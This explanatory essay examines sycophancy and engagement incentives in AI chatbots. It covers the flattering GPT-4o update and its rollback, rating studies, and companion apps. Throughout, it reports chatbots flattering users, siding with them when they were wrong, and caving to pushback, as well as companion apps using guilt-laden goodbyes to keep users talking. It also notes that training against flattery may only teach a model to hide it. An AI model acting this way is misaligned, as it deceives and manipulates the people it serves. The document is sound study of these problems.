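A visit has two stretches. In the first, the reflective part is still interested. This lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a gain of v − W. In the second, the reflective part has had enough but the impulsive part keeps going, for p/(1 − p) items on average, and each of these costs W. Adding the stretches together gives:

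average benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

average length of visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the average benefit would be negative, she doesn't visit at all. With W = 1 and v = 2, some results are:

| Content | q | p | Items per visit | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Somewhat moreish | 0.8 | 1/2 | 6 | 4 |
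| Very moreish | 0.8 | 5/6 | 10 | 0 |

The company can measure how long a user's visit lasts but not how much she benefits from it. Content that holds her interest longer and content that is very moreish both double her visit from 5 items to 10, so both would pass an A/B test that compared time spent. She gains 10 units of benefit from the first and nothing from the second.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness (p) varies, visits are longest at exactly the setting where the user gets nothing out of them. If the company raises p any further, she stops visiting, and the length of her visits drops from 10 items to none. The company would see engagement rise steadily until some of its most devoted users suddenly deleted their accounts.

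Moreish content is often more enjoyable too. Suppose that in the same example v rises with p, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. The benefit then grows from 5 to a peak of 6 at p = 1/2, then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9 and visits last more than 13 items. Longer visits are a good sign only up to the peak, and the company cannot tell from the length of visits alone whether it has passed that point. It needs some other information about its users, and Kleinberg and colleagues think that even a small amount would help.

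The model partly supports the market thesis. A user who can tell that a product does her more harm than good will stop using it, so the company cannot push her benefit below zero. But it can reduce her benefit to almost zero and still keep her as a customer. A renewed subscription therefore shows that she expects to be better off with the product than without it, but gives little evidence about whether a less habit-forming version would serve her better.

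The model also assumes that the reflective part judges its own benefit correctly. This is reasonable for chips, which people regret soon after eating them. But if a chatbot has convinced the man who walked out of his brother's wedding that he was right, he has no regret to act on and may think, on reflection, that the conversation went well. Flattery can change the judgment that the model relies on to tell good content from bad.

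### A slight taste for flattery, after training

People may rate an AI's answer highly because it told them they were right, and training magnifies even a weak preference for such answers. Ratings may therefore not be a safer training signal than minutes of use, even though they ask people for their opinion.

In the earlier example, a 60% preference for the flattering reply gave it a score lead of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 under the Bradley–Terry model. A system that always picks the higher-scoring reply will flatter every time, and it would do the same if only 51% of raters preferred flattery. The lead is also 0.41 whether each rater prefers flattery 60% of the time, or six raters in ten always want flattery and the other four always want frankness. In the second case, four people in ten never get the kind of reply they consistently ask for.

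Choosing among several drafts has a similar effect. Suppose one draft in ten is flattering, the drafts are otherwise equally good, and the scoring favors flattery. If the system writes ten drafts and gives the user the highest-scoring one, the user gets a flattering reply 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10). With fifty drafts, the figure is more than 99%.

Real replies differ in many ways besides flattery, and some of those differences work against it. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, were among the first to check actual rating data for a preference for flattery. They first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologized and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of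 questions. The problem persisted in later models. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites tests on seven model families in which models agreed with incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average after a simple statement of opinion.

To test whether human ratings encouraged sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 pairs of replies that Anthropic's paid raters had compared. They had GPT-4 describe each pair by 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or more assertive, and estimated how each feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors of the raters' choices. But raters also favored truthful replies, and no single feature raised an even chance of being preferred above about 56%. When the researchers used the reward model behind Claude 2 to select replies, some kinds of sycophancy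 became more common and others rarer. The selected replies were more truthful when the researchers gave the same reward model a conversation in which the user had explicitly asked for the truth.

Newer data suggest that 60% was a fair guess for some groups of raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues took three sets of human comparisons and used an AI grader to judge how strongly each reply agreed with the user. The table shows how often raters preferred the more agreeable reply, leaving out ties. The last column covers cases in which the user made a wrong claim about a moral or personal matter. It gives the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

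| Data set | Who chose | Wins for the more agreeable reply | Margin when the user was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public, on their own questions | 59% | +23.4 points |
| HH-RLHF | Paid raters imagining that they had asked | 59% | +3.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, in a study of diverse values | 52% | −2.3 points |

Much of the general preference for agreement is harmless, because it is often strongest where the user is right. When the user is wrong about a personal matter, raters' preferences seem to depend on whose question it is. People asking for themselves strongly preferred agreement, people pretending to ask preferred it slightly, and people judging from outside leaned toward the correction. As the stakes of the question rose, the margin for agreement roughly doubled in Chatbot Arena, from 7.8 to 16.3 points, but fell from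 12.5 to 2.9 among the paid raters of HH-RLHF. The three data sets also differ in their questions and in the AI models that wrote the replies, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from the raters. If the pattern holds up, it is a problem for the reward premise, because the people most like paying customers are the ones who reward flattery when they are wrong.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

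In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. Disputes are a good test of this because the user has a stake in being right and someone else has a different story. The researchers showed 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who behaved badly. Readers had ruled against the writer in every post, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of statements describing harmful conduct, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Overall, they affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers set the human rate for the forum posts at 0% because they had chosen only posts that readers had condemned, so the gap on those posts exaggerates the difference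 between a chatbot and a typical reader.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves as the person the forum had condemned and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real quarrel of their own and discussed it over eight rounds with either a flattering chatbot that approved of their actions or one that disapproved.

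After a single exchange, participants who read or heard the flattering reply felt more in the right than those who got the frank one. On a seven-point scale, the difference was about 2.0 and 1.5 points in the imagined disputes and 1.0 point in the real ones. They were also less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by about 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 points respectively. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had received the frank reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received the flattering one.

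Participants also rated the flattering version's replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more, and, in both the imagined and the real disputes, said they were 13% more likely to come back to it. Some described it as objective, fair or honest. A warm, human style changed people's judgment of the quarrel no more than a neutral style did. Participants who thought a machine had written the reply trusted it less than those who thought a person had, but it swayed them just as much.

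This is probably a clear failure of the reward premise in the imagined disputes, where many outsiders had agreed that the participant was in the wrong. The real quarrels are harder to interpret because nobody knew who had been right. Some participants presumably deserved the chatbot's support, so a chatbot that disapproved of everyone must have misled a few of them. The experiments also had no neutral chatbot because, Cheng and colleagues explain, readers tended to take neutral replies as mild approval. Without one, part of the gap could come from the frank chatbot making people more apologetic, and it's hardly surprising that people preferred approval to blame.

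Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four versions of one language model. One was told to put accuracy first while remaining respectful, one to be gently supportive, and one to agree with almost anything. The fourth had no special instructions. In a separate test, a user argued repeatedly for wrong answers. The accuracy-first version still gave the correct answer at the end 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the one without special instructions and 9% for the one told to agree with almost anything. Then 200 people each discussed subjects such as a four-day working week with one of the four versions.

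Participants gave the accuracy-first version 3.7 out of 5 for respect and the most flattering version 4.5. They were also less satisfied with the accuracy-first version than with the others, and they trusted it less than the ordinary version. These ratings seem to conflict with what people say they want. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which respondents named truthfulness more often than any other quality they hoped for in AI. One explanation is that the accuracy-first chatbot expressed disagreement clumsily. Its instructions changed both its manner and its opinions, and the researchers could not separate the effects of the two.

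Making the chatbot more flattering than usual didn't improve its ratings either, and Conlon and Schwardmann found that ratings dipped slightly when they added flattery. Together, the two experiments suggest that approval rises as a chatbot goes from frank to its usual level of flattery, then levels off. If so, companies have little reason to make chatbots ever more fawning. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 54 other language models, all of them gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, but they found no clear increase since 2024. The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 may have gone past the point that users like. But if the usual level is already too high for people who are in the wrong, companies have no reason to reduce it, because their ratings would fall.

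### Three weeks of flattering advice

One conversation is a short time to find out what is good for someone. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) followed people for three weeks and included a neutral chatbot, which Cheng and colleagues had lacked. They built it by running each reply through the language model a second time to remove any approving words.

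Researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a flattering, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and those with a chatbot talked with it twelve times about personal matters. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. People with the flattering chatbot found their conversations more helpful throughout, and their sense that it understood them grew over the three weeks even though it remembered nothing between sessions. By the end, they were almost as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to their friends and family.

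Users of the flattering chatbot were less satisfied with their interactions with other people than users of the neutral one. They averaged 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. They spent no less time with others and did not feel less understood by them. But Ibrahim and colleagues found that they felt nearly as well understood by the chatbot as by the people in their lives, and that the narrowing gap between the two accounted for about 41% of the loss in satisfaction.

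The effect is small, and the researchers had preregistered this measure only as exploratory. People who used the flattering chatbot were no less humble about their opinions than people who used the neutral one, and their mood was no worse. In a further study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering version did not make people blame the other party in a conflict more than a conversation with the neutral version did. This suggests some of the large effects Cheng and colleagues found came from comparing approval with disapproval, though the two teams measured slightly different things.

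Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 participants talk briefly with all three kinds of chatbot, unlabeled and in random order, and 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the flattering one. Those who chose it said it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice, and those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to say that theirs gave objective advice.

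45% of participants chose a chatbot that did not flatter them, which is some evidence that many users want candor when they can compare. In another of these experiments, 228 people rated the kinds of support they would want from a chatbot or from someone close to them, and they valued emotional support and reassurance much more from people. Yet participants who preferred the flattering chatbot gave feeling understood as their main reason. So what people said they wanted from a machine differed from what they went back for. A defender of users' choices could reply that they had discovered something they liked, and that enjoying being understood by a machine need not be a mistake.

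### Where ratings and interests agree

The experiments best support the reward premise for problems whose answers can be checked. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants were more likely to ask for a chatbot's help on difficult tasks and on tasks with a right answer. They also tended to ask for it where they later found the conversation more useful, as one would expect if they knew their own needs. However, the more flattering chatbot made participants surer of their decisions than the ordinary one did, while it appeared to reduce their errors by less. In daily life, the tax office eventually corrects a wrong tax return, but the correction may come too late to affect the user's rating of the chatbot.

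Naveed and Fain had 198 people draft two emails, one of them a complaint about noisy neighbors, and revise them with feedback from one of their four chatbots. An AI grader scored the drafts from 0 to 5. They improved by about 0.3 points on average, and the final versions were equally good whichever chatbot had commented. On a task this easy, people who prefer praise lose nothing measurable by getting it. The result is weaker evidence about a novelist showing a chatbot her first manuscript, because she might spend years acting on its opinion.

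Ratings and interests diverge most in personal advice. The user supplies the only account of what happened, and the person who could correct it is not in the conversation. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person or that person's point of view. Timing makes this worse, because a company can use a thumbs-up button to record the user's immediate pleasure at being told they were right, but it collects no data on harm that builds up over years, such as estrangement from a brother. None of these experiments lasted longer than three weeks, so the effect of a year of such advice is unknown.

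This raises the charge of paternalism again, because somebody has to decide that the apology was the better outcome. Cheng and colleagues treat willingness to repair a relationship as good for the user, and usually it is, but some relationships are better left broken. The evidence from Ibrahim and colleagues is less open to this objection because their participants reported their own satisfaction, but it is also much weaker. No one in these studies went back to the participants months later, showed them the conversation and asked whether they were glad of the advice. Asking this would let users overrule the researchers as well as the chatbot. An AI company could do so cheaply, since it already has the conversation and the customer's email address.

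## The flattering GPT-4o update and how OpenAI repaired it

In spring 2025, OpenAI used A/B tests to help choose between new versions of ChatGPT, and an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, did well in them. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw it because it flattered people absurdly.

The GPT-4o update is the best-documented test of the repair premise, that sellers notice faults and fix the cause, not only the symptom. OpenAI published two explanations within a week. Later that year, the New York Times published *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), which draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

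### From release to rollback

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the GPT-4o update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. One asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. In its longer explanation, OpenAI admitted that the model had also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

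Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives with every conversation. On Monday it began replacing the faulty update with the previous version of GPT-4o for some 500 million weekly users, which took about 24 hours. Neither OpenAI's own account nor the Times mentions pressure from a regulator or a court.

This speed is good evidence for the market thesis. Neither account reports a wave of cancelled subscriptions, so OpenAI was probably protecting its reputation, which is also a commercial incentive. It is less likely that OpenAI acted on principle alone, because it had released the update despite doubts from its own staff.

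However, the complaints came only from people who disliked the flattery. In March, a month before the update, Altman and other leaders had received puzzling emails about an earlier version from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, but nothing like April's emergency followed. Public complaints are a good way to find flattery that is crude enough to be funny, but they are a poor way to find flattery that works, because the people who believe it don't see a fault to report.

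### How the flattery got past the tests

The update combined several changes meant to help the model learn more from users' feedback, make better use of what it remembered about each user, and draw on fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI also found that memory sometimes made flattery worse, though it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

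This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how small changes can add up to a large one. Suppose the main reward signal scores a flattering reply 1.0 below a frank one, and each of three changes adds 0.4 in favor of the flattering reply. Before training, the model gives the two replies equally often. As in the earlier example, β = 5, so training multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(5 × lead), where the lead is the flattering reply's total score minus the frank one's.

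| Changes included | Lead of the flattering reply | Share of flattering replies |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 0.7% |
| One | −0.6 | 5% |
| Two | −0.2 | 27% |
| All three | +0.2 | 73% |

Someone testing any one change would see flattery rise from under 1% of replies to 5%, which is easy to miss without a test designed to find it. Flattery rises sharply only when the changes are combined. This is a simplification, because better memory and fresher data do not work by adding to a score, but it shows why OpenAI learned little about the full update from testing each change separately.

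Lambert (2025) suggests in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* why the new signal was risky. An ordinary reward model learns from pairs of replies, while a thumbs-up rates a single reply without a comparison. He infers that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict the thumbs ratings, and that this model was probably too easy to exploit. He writes that when several rewards are combined, training improves whichever is simplest.

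He also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the person who writes the question also rates the answer, as is always the case with a thumbs-up. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data fit this explanation, since members of the public rating answers to their own questions strongly preferred answers that agreed with them when they were wrong.

OpenAI then had three chances to catch the fault before release. The first was its offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behavior already discouraged it. The Times reports that Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022.

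The A/B test was the second chance to catch the flattery. According to four employees, users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. The test worked as intended but led to the wrong conclusion. It is a real case of the problem that Kleinberg and colleagues describe, in which a company cannot tell from return visits whether its users are better off.

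The last check was a hands-on trial by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A team member told the Times that HH felt off. The team found its praise excessive and thought it pushed too hard to keep people chatting.

Accounts differ on how clearly anyone identified the problem. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. It says some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and some thought the model "felt" slightly off. Three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel specifically to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI noticed the fault and released the update anyway, which weakens the repair premise more than an honest oversight would.

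OpenAI launched the GPT-4o update because the users who tried it had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision. The programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers who had talked to the model.

Lambert thinks the flattering update resulted from a measurement error, while some of his acquaintances saw it as a deliberate attempt to hook users. He argues that researchers are trained to trust numbers over hunches, and the numbers looked good. He adds that, judging from his conversations with people who train model behavior at the leading companies, they aren't thinking about user retention at all.

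The trainers did not make the decision alone. In early 2023 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, began tracking how often people used it, over some colleagues' objections. By April 2025 the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure of success. If a company builds several versions and prefers the one people return to most, it is selecting for engagement, whatever its trainers intend.

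### What the rollback left in place

OpenAI restored a version from late March, known internally as GG. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman had said on X made ChatGPT too sycophantic. But it was also better than its predecessors at math, science and coding, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. The company therefore undid the update that people were mocking and went back to one that was still sycophantic, but less so.

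Shah told AI Impacts he expected researchers to fix the causes of problems, not the symptoms, but OpenAI's April response mostly treated symptoms. OpenAI later acknowledged that a system prompt is easy to change but affects a model's replies less than further training does. Restoring GG removed the newest source of flattery but left the older ones.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI blamed the flattery on too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction instead. In a second, longer explanation, it promised to block releases over personality or honesty problems even when A/B tests looked good, and to make sycophancy tests part of the release process. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

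Such rules address the cause, since the update got through because testers liked it. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI follows the rules. A change in the models themselves would be better evidence, and one came about three months later.

### Training against flattery

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model, describes how OpenAI trained the model directly against sycophancy. The company took conversations typical of real use, scored the model's replies for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward signal. In April, users' approval had entered training without a strong enough counterweight, which the sycophancy score now provided.

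OpenAI then tested the new models on a fixed set of messages likely to draw out flattery. GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052, and the GPT-5 version that reasons at length before answering 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests with real users, the standard GPT-5 model was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o for free users and 75% less often for paying users.

The 69% to 75% fall in sycophantic replies with GPT-5 was relative to the most recent GPT-4o, months after OpenAI had rolled back the April version. The GPT-4o still in use gave such replies three to four times as often as GPT-5, so the rollback had evidently left a lot to fix.

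OpenAI did the scoring itself and had trained the model on a similar kind of score. The LessWrong post *GPT-5s Are Alive* accepts that making extreme flattery less blatant is a large improvement for now, but warns that training against one bad behavior may only teach a model to hide it. For example, a chatbot might stop calling a business plan brilliant but still list six reasons to go ahead and two to wait. Users would be less likely to notice this than outright praise, and a grader looking for praise might also miss it. This subtler bias is common. Conlon and Schwardmann found it in all 54 language models they compared.

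Independent testers found GPT-5 better at handling mental health problems, where validation is most dangerous. In October 2025 the nonprofit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at a Stanford lab compared it with GPT-4o. Nina Vasan, the lab's director, said GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the particular condition, but could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. A lab at MIT found that it did much better in simulated mental health crises but still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots.

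OpenAI updated the default model again on October 3. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that more than 170 mental health experts helped with this work, and that replies falling short of the company's standards for people in distress became 65% to 80% less common.

OpenAI eventually changed the training, before the parents of a California teenager sued it later in August over his suicide. Shah's forecast fits GPT-5 much better than it fits the April rollback.

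### The customers who wanted GPT-4o back

When GPT-5 arrived, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users protested, saying the new model was colder and they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), which describes GPT-4o as known for a people-pleasing style.

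Some subscribers preferred GPT-4o for reasons other than its flattery. OpenAI (2026) later explained that they had wanted more time to move their work to the new model, especially generating creative ideas, and had liked GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. A chatbot can be warm and still disagree with its users, but subscribers who asked for GPT-4o's warmth got its flattery too.

OpenAI kept adjusting the product to please these customers. In mid-October Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems, so ChatGPT could again act like a friend for users who wanted that. Users could now choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly". The protesters' feedback also directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

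The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. Four people who saw the message told the Times that he described the greatest competitive pressure the company had ever faced and said the safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the Times that the company aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks whether people return, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful to them. HH had also done well on this measure, which is a reasonable one to track.

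OpenAI responded to its customers in April by withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update within days, which a defender of the market thesis can cite as evidence. But responding to customers worked against the repair in August, when OpenAI brought back a model that was nearly three times as sycophantic as its replacement in the company's own tests.

Even the April episode is less favorable to the forecasts than it looks. People in the A/B test had preferred HH, and the Times attributes the outcry to OpenAI's most vocal users. Neither account contains evidence that most users disliked the update. One possible explanation is that people in the test saw only their own conversations, where praise could pass for a sincere opinion, while people online saw the same praise given to everybody's ideas, including the soggy cereal. OpenAI may well have overruled its average customer to satisfy its critics.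 That was probably good for users, but it happened because the critics were loud and the flattery was ridiculous, and a seller cannot rely on either.

OpenAI permanently removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. It had announced the date on January 29, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now offered the warmth and customization people missed. Even 0.1% was a lot of people, since ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in late 2025. Only subscribers had been able to choose GPT-4o since August 2025. On February 10, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reported that some users were trying to recreate the model.

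Business, enterprise and education customers could use GPT-4o in custom versions of ChatGPT until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Outside developers could still build products on it after that. Few people were using the model when OpenAI retired it from its own app, so the decision is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would have retired a flattering model that was still popular.

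### Whether the repair lasted

A fix to the cause of the flattery should carry over to later models. By July 2026 OpenAI's flagship was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has no section on sycophancy like the one in the GPT-5 report. Its closest measures come from long conversations in which a simulated user tries to get bad replies from the model. One set covers mental health and another covers emotional reliance, an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot. The table shows the percentage of replies that broke OpenAI's rules.

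| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 24.7 | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18.0 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9 | 4.7 |

OpenAI deliberately made these tests difficult, so ordinary users would see far fewer failures. The tests do not measure flattery itself, but they show that good behavior in one model did not reliably carry over to the next. GPT-5.5 did much worse than GPT-5.4 on both measures, and GPT-5.6 Sol recovered fully on mental health but only partly on emotional reliance.

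OpenAI did at least have tests that could reveal the relapse, which it lacked in April 2025, but it is less clear how it uses them. GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster model released in May 2026, scored slightly lower for emotional reliance, though the drop was not statistically significant. OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) that it saw no increase in undesirable replies during trials with real users, and promises to investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed. Reviewing real conversations for harmful replies is a much better check than asking users whether they liked the replies.

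Anthropic still publishes a score for sycophancy, which it defines as unprompted and excessive praise, agreement or contrition. Its automated audit rates models from 1 to 10, where lower is better. According to *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), Claude Opus 5 averaged 1.77 and its successor, Opus 5.5, averaged 1.60, over roughly 4,000 test conversations each. Anthropic graded its own models, and readers cannot compare these scores with OpenAI's.

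Outside researchers are better placed to compare companies. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) covers eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship since September. The researchers replay a conversation with only the user's line changed, to separate the effect of the user's pressure from the ordinary variation in a model's answers. GPT-4o is not among the eleven, so the study offers no direct comparison with it. The requests also include no record of earlier conversations, although OpenAI had found that ChatGPT's memory of a user could make the flattery worse.

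## Companion chatbots and whether harm loses customers

Companion chatbots, which people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support, are a harder test of the premise that harming users costs the seller money. The people who got OpenAI to withdraw its flattering update disliked being flattered, but customers of companion chatbots have usually come for affection. Harm can cost a seller money if customers leave or a court makes it pay. There is reason to doubt that companion customers will leave, because someone who has come to depend on a chatbot may be worse off as a result and also use it more.

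### How companion apps earn money

The best-known companion apps include Replika, Chai, Talkie, PolyBuzz and Character.AI. They make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*). At the time of that study, PolyBuzz, Talkie and Chai carried advertisements. Of the six apps examined, only Flourish, a wellness companion that operates as a public benefit corporation, sold no premium extras.

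Companion apps took in $150 million on mobile phones in the first quarter of 2026, more than twelve times as much as in the same quarter of 2023, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). The first lawsuit over a teenager's death came midway through that period. Bad publicity may have slowed the growth or moved people from one app to another, but total spending still rose greatly.

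More use does not always mean more profit, because the seller pays for computing every time the chatbot replies. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee brings in the same money whether she chats for ten minutes a day or three hours, but three hours cost more to serve. An app funded by subscriptions gains most from people who stay for many months, while one funded by advertising also gains from long sessions.

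Character.AI's revenue did not cover its computing costs in 2025, even though people used it heavily. Before it closed its chats to minors, it had 20 million monthly users, who spent an average of 80 minutes a day chatting, according to its chief executive at the time. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* compares this with 84 minutes for YouTube and 70 for Instagram. The company spent about $10 million a month on computing in 2025, and its total revenue peaked at $5.3 million a month, according to the court declaration summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). Computing therefore cost roughly 50 cents per user per month, while revenue was at most 27 cents. The company added advertisements in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026, which tied its income more closely to the time people spent. It filed for bankruptcy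 on October 12, 2026.

### How many people use them

Estimates of how many teenagers use AI for company or support differ widely because surveys measure different things. In 2025 Common Sense Media found that more than 70% of American teenagers used chatbots for companionship and that half did so regularly, according to TRT Global's *ChatGPT antaa nuorille vaarallisia neuvoja huumeista, alkoholista ja itsemurhasta*. In a Pew Research Center survey, 57% of teenagers said they used AI to find information, 54% for homework, 47% for fun and only 12% for emotional support or advice. Business Standard's *How do teens use AI companions?*, which cites the Pew survey, adds that three in ten American teenagers now use AI daily and that between 8% and 11% use it to feel less lonely.

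A teenager who jokes with a cartoon pirate chatbot might well count as a companion user in one survey and as someone having fun in the other. A survey of 1,060 teenagers, cited in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), also found that 12% used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. If that figure is about right, the group most exposed to harm is roughly one American teenager in eight, or about two and a half million people.

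Adult use is harder to measure because companies publish totals for all ages. De Freitas and colleagues estimate that companion apps have hundreds of millions of users worldwide. People also use general chatbots as companions. If 1% of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late 2025 did so, that would be 8 million people, or two-fifths of Character.AI's audience before the ban.

### What keeps people talking

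Companion apps give their chatbots personas, and people grow attached to these characters in a way they rarely do to a search engine. Character.AI offered more than 10 million characters, most made by users, and advertised "AI that feels alive", according to Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety. When Replika removed its erotic roleplay feature, some users described something like grief.

Memory strengthens the attachment. A character that remembers a user's history is more useful to her and harder to replace, because a rival app would start without that history. When Character.AI chose a buyer for its platform in December 2026, it assured users in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that they would keep their characters and chat histories. Some apps also start conversations through phone notifications in the character's voice, so users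 don't have to think of the app to open it.

De Freitas and colleagues studied what happens when a user tries to leave a conversation with a chatbot. People often say goodbye instead of closing the window. In three collections of real conversations, between 11.5% and 23% contained a farewell, and the share exceeded half among the longest conversations. The heaviest users are therefore the most likely to tell the app they are leaving.

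The researchers then tested the six most-downloaded companion apps. The language model GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with the app's chatbot and said goodbye. The chatbots replied manipulatively to 37% of 1,200 farewells. The researchers identified six tactics, including guilt ("You're leaving already?"), hints that the user would miss something, such as a selfie the character had just taken, and language in which the character holds the user back.

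In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies raised activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People normally write almost nothing after saying goodbye, so the added time may have been short. Participants stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. An app that measured only minutes would count the extra time as engagement even when users stayed because they were angry.

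The last experiment gives the market thesis some support. The same tactics made people more likely to say they would leave the app, speak badly of it and consider the company legally liable. Needy or coercive replies had the strongest effect. However, these people were only stating their intentions, and they had no long relationship with the chatbot to give up.

Whether the trick pays depends on a trade-off that the seller can calculate. Suppose a user spends m minutes a month on an app and has a chance c of leaving for good each month. She stays 1/c months on average, so

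expected total use = m / c

With m = 600 and c = 0.20, the total is 3,000 minutes. If manipulative goodbyes raise use (m) by 5% and the chance of leaving (c) to 0.22, the total falls to about 2,860. If c rises only to 0.205, the total grows to about 3,070. Manipulative goodbyes benefit the seller whenever they raise use by a larger percentage than they raise the chance of leaving.

A short A/B test could mislead the seller. In the losing case, the extra minutes would appear at once, but after two weeks 11.7% of the manipulated users would have left, compared with 10.6% of the others. With 5,000 people in each group, that gap could be due to chance. The seller has to wait long enough to connect the departures with their cause. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps lose many users over time, so departures are a real threat to them.

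### Relief from loneliness, and dependence

Companion chatbots help some people. Randomized experiments described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* found that talking to one temporarily relieved loneliness because users felt heard. It helped more than watching YouTube, journaling or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In a six-week study, college students who received a wellness companion ended with better emotional and general well-being than those who did not.

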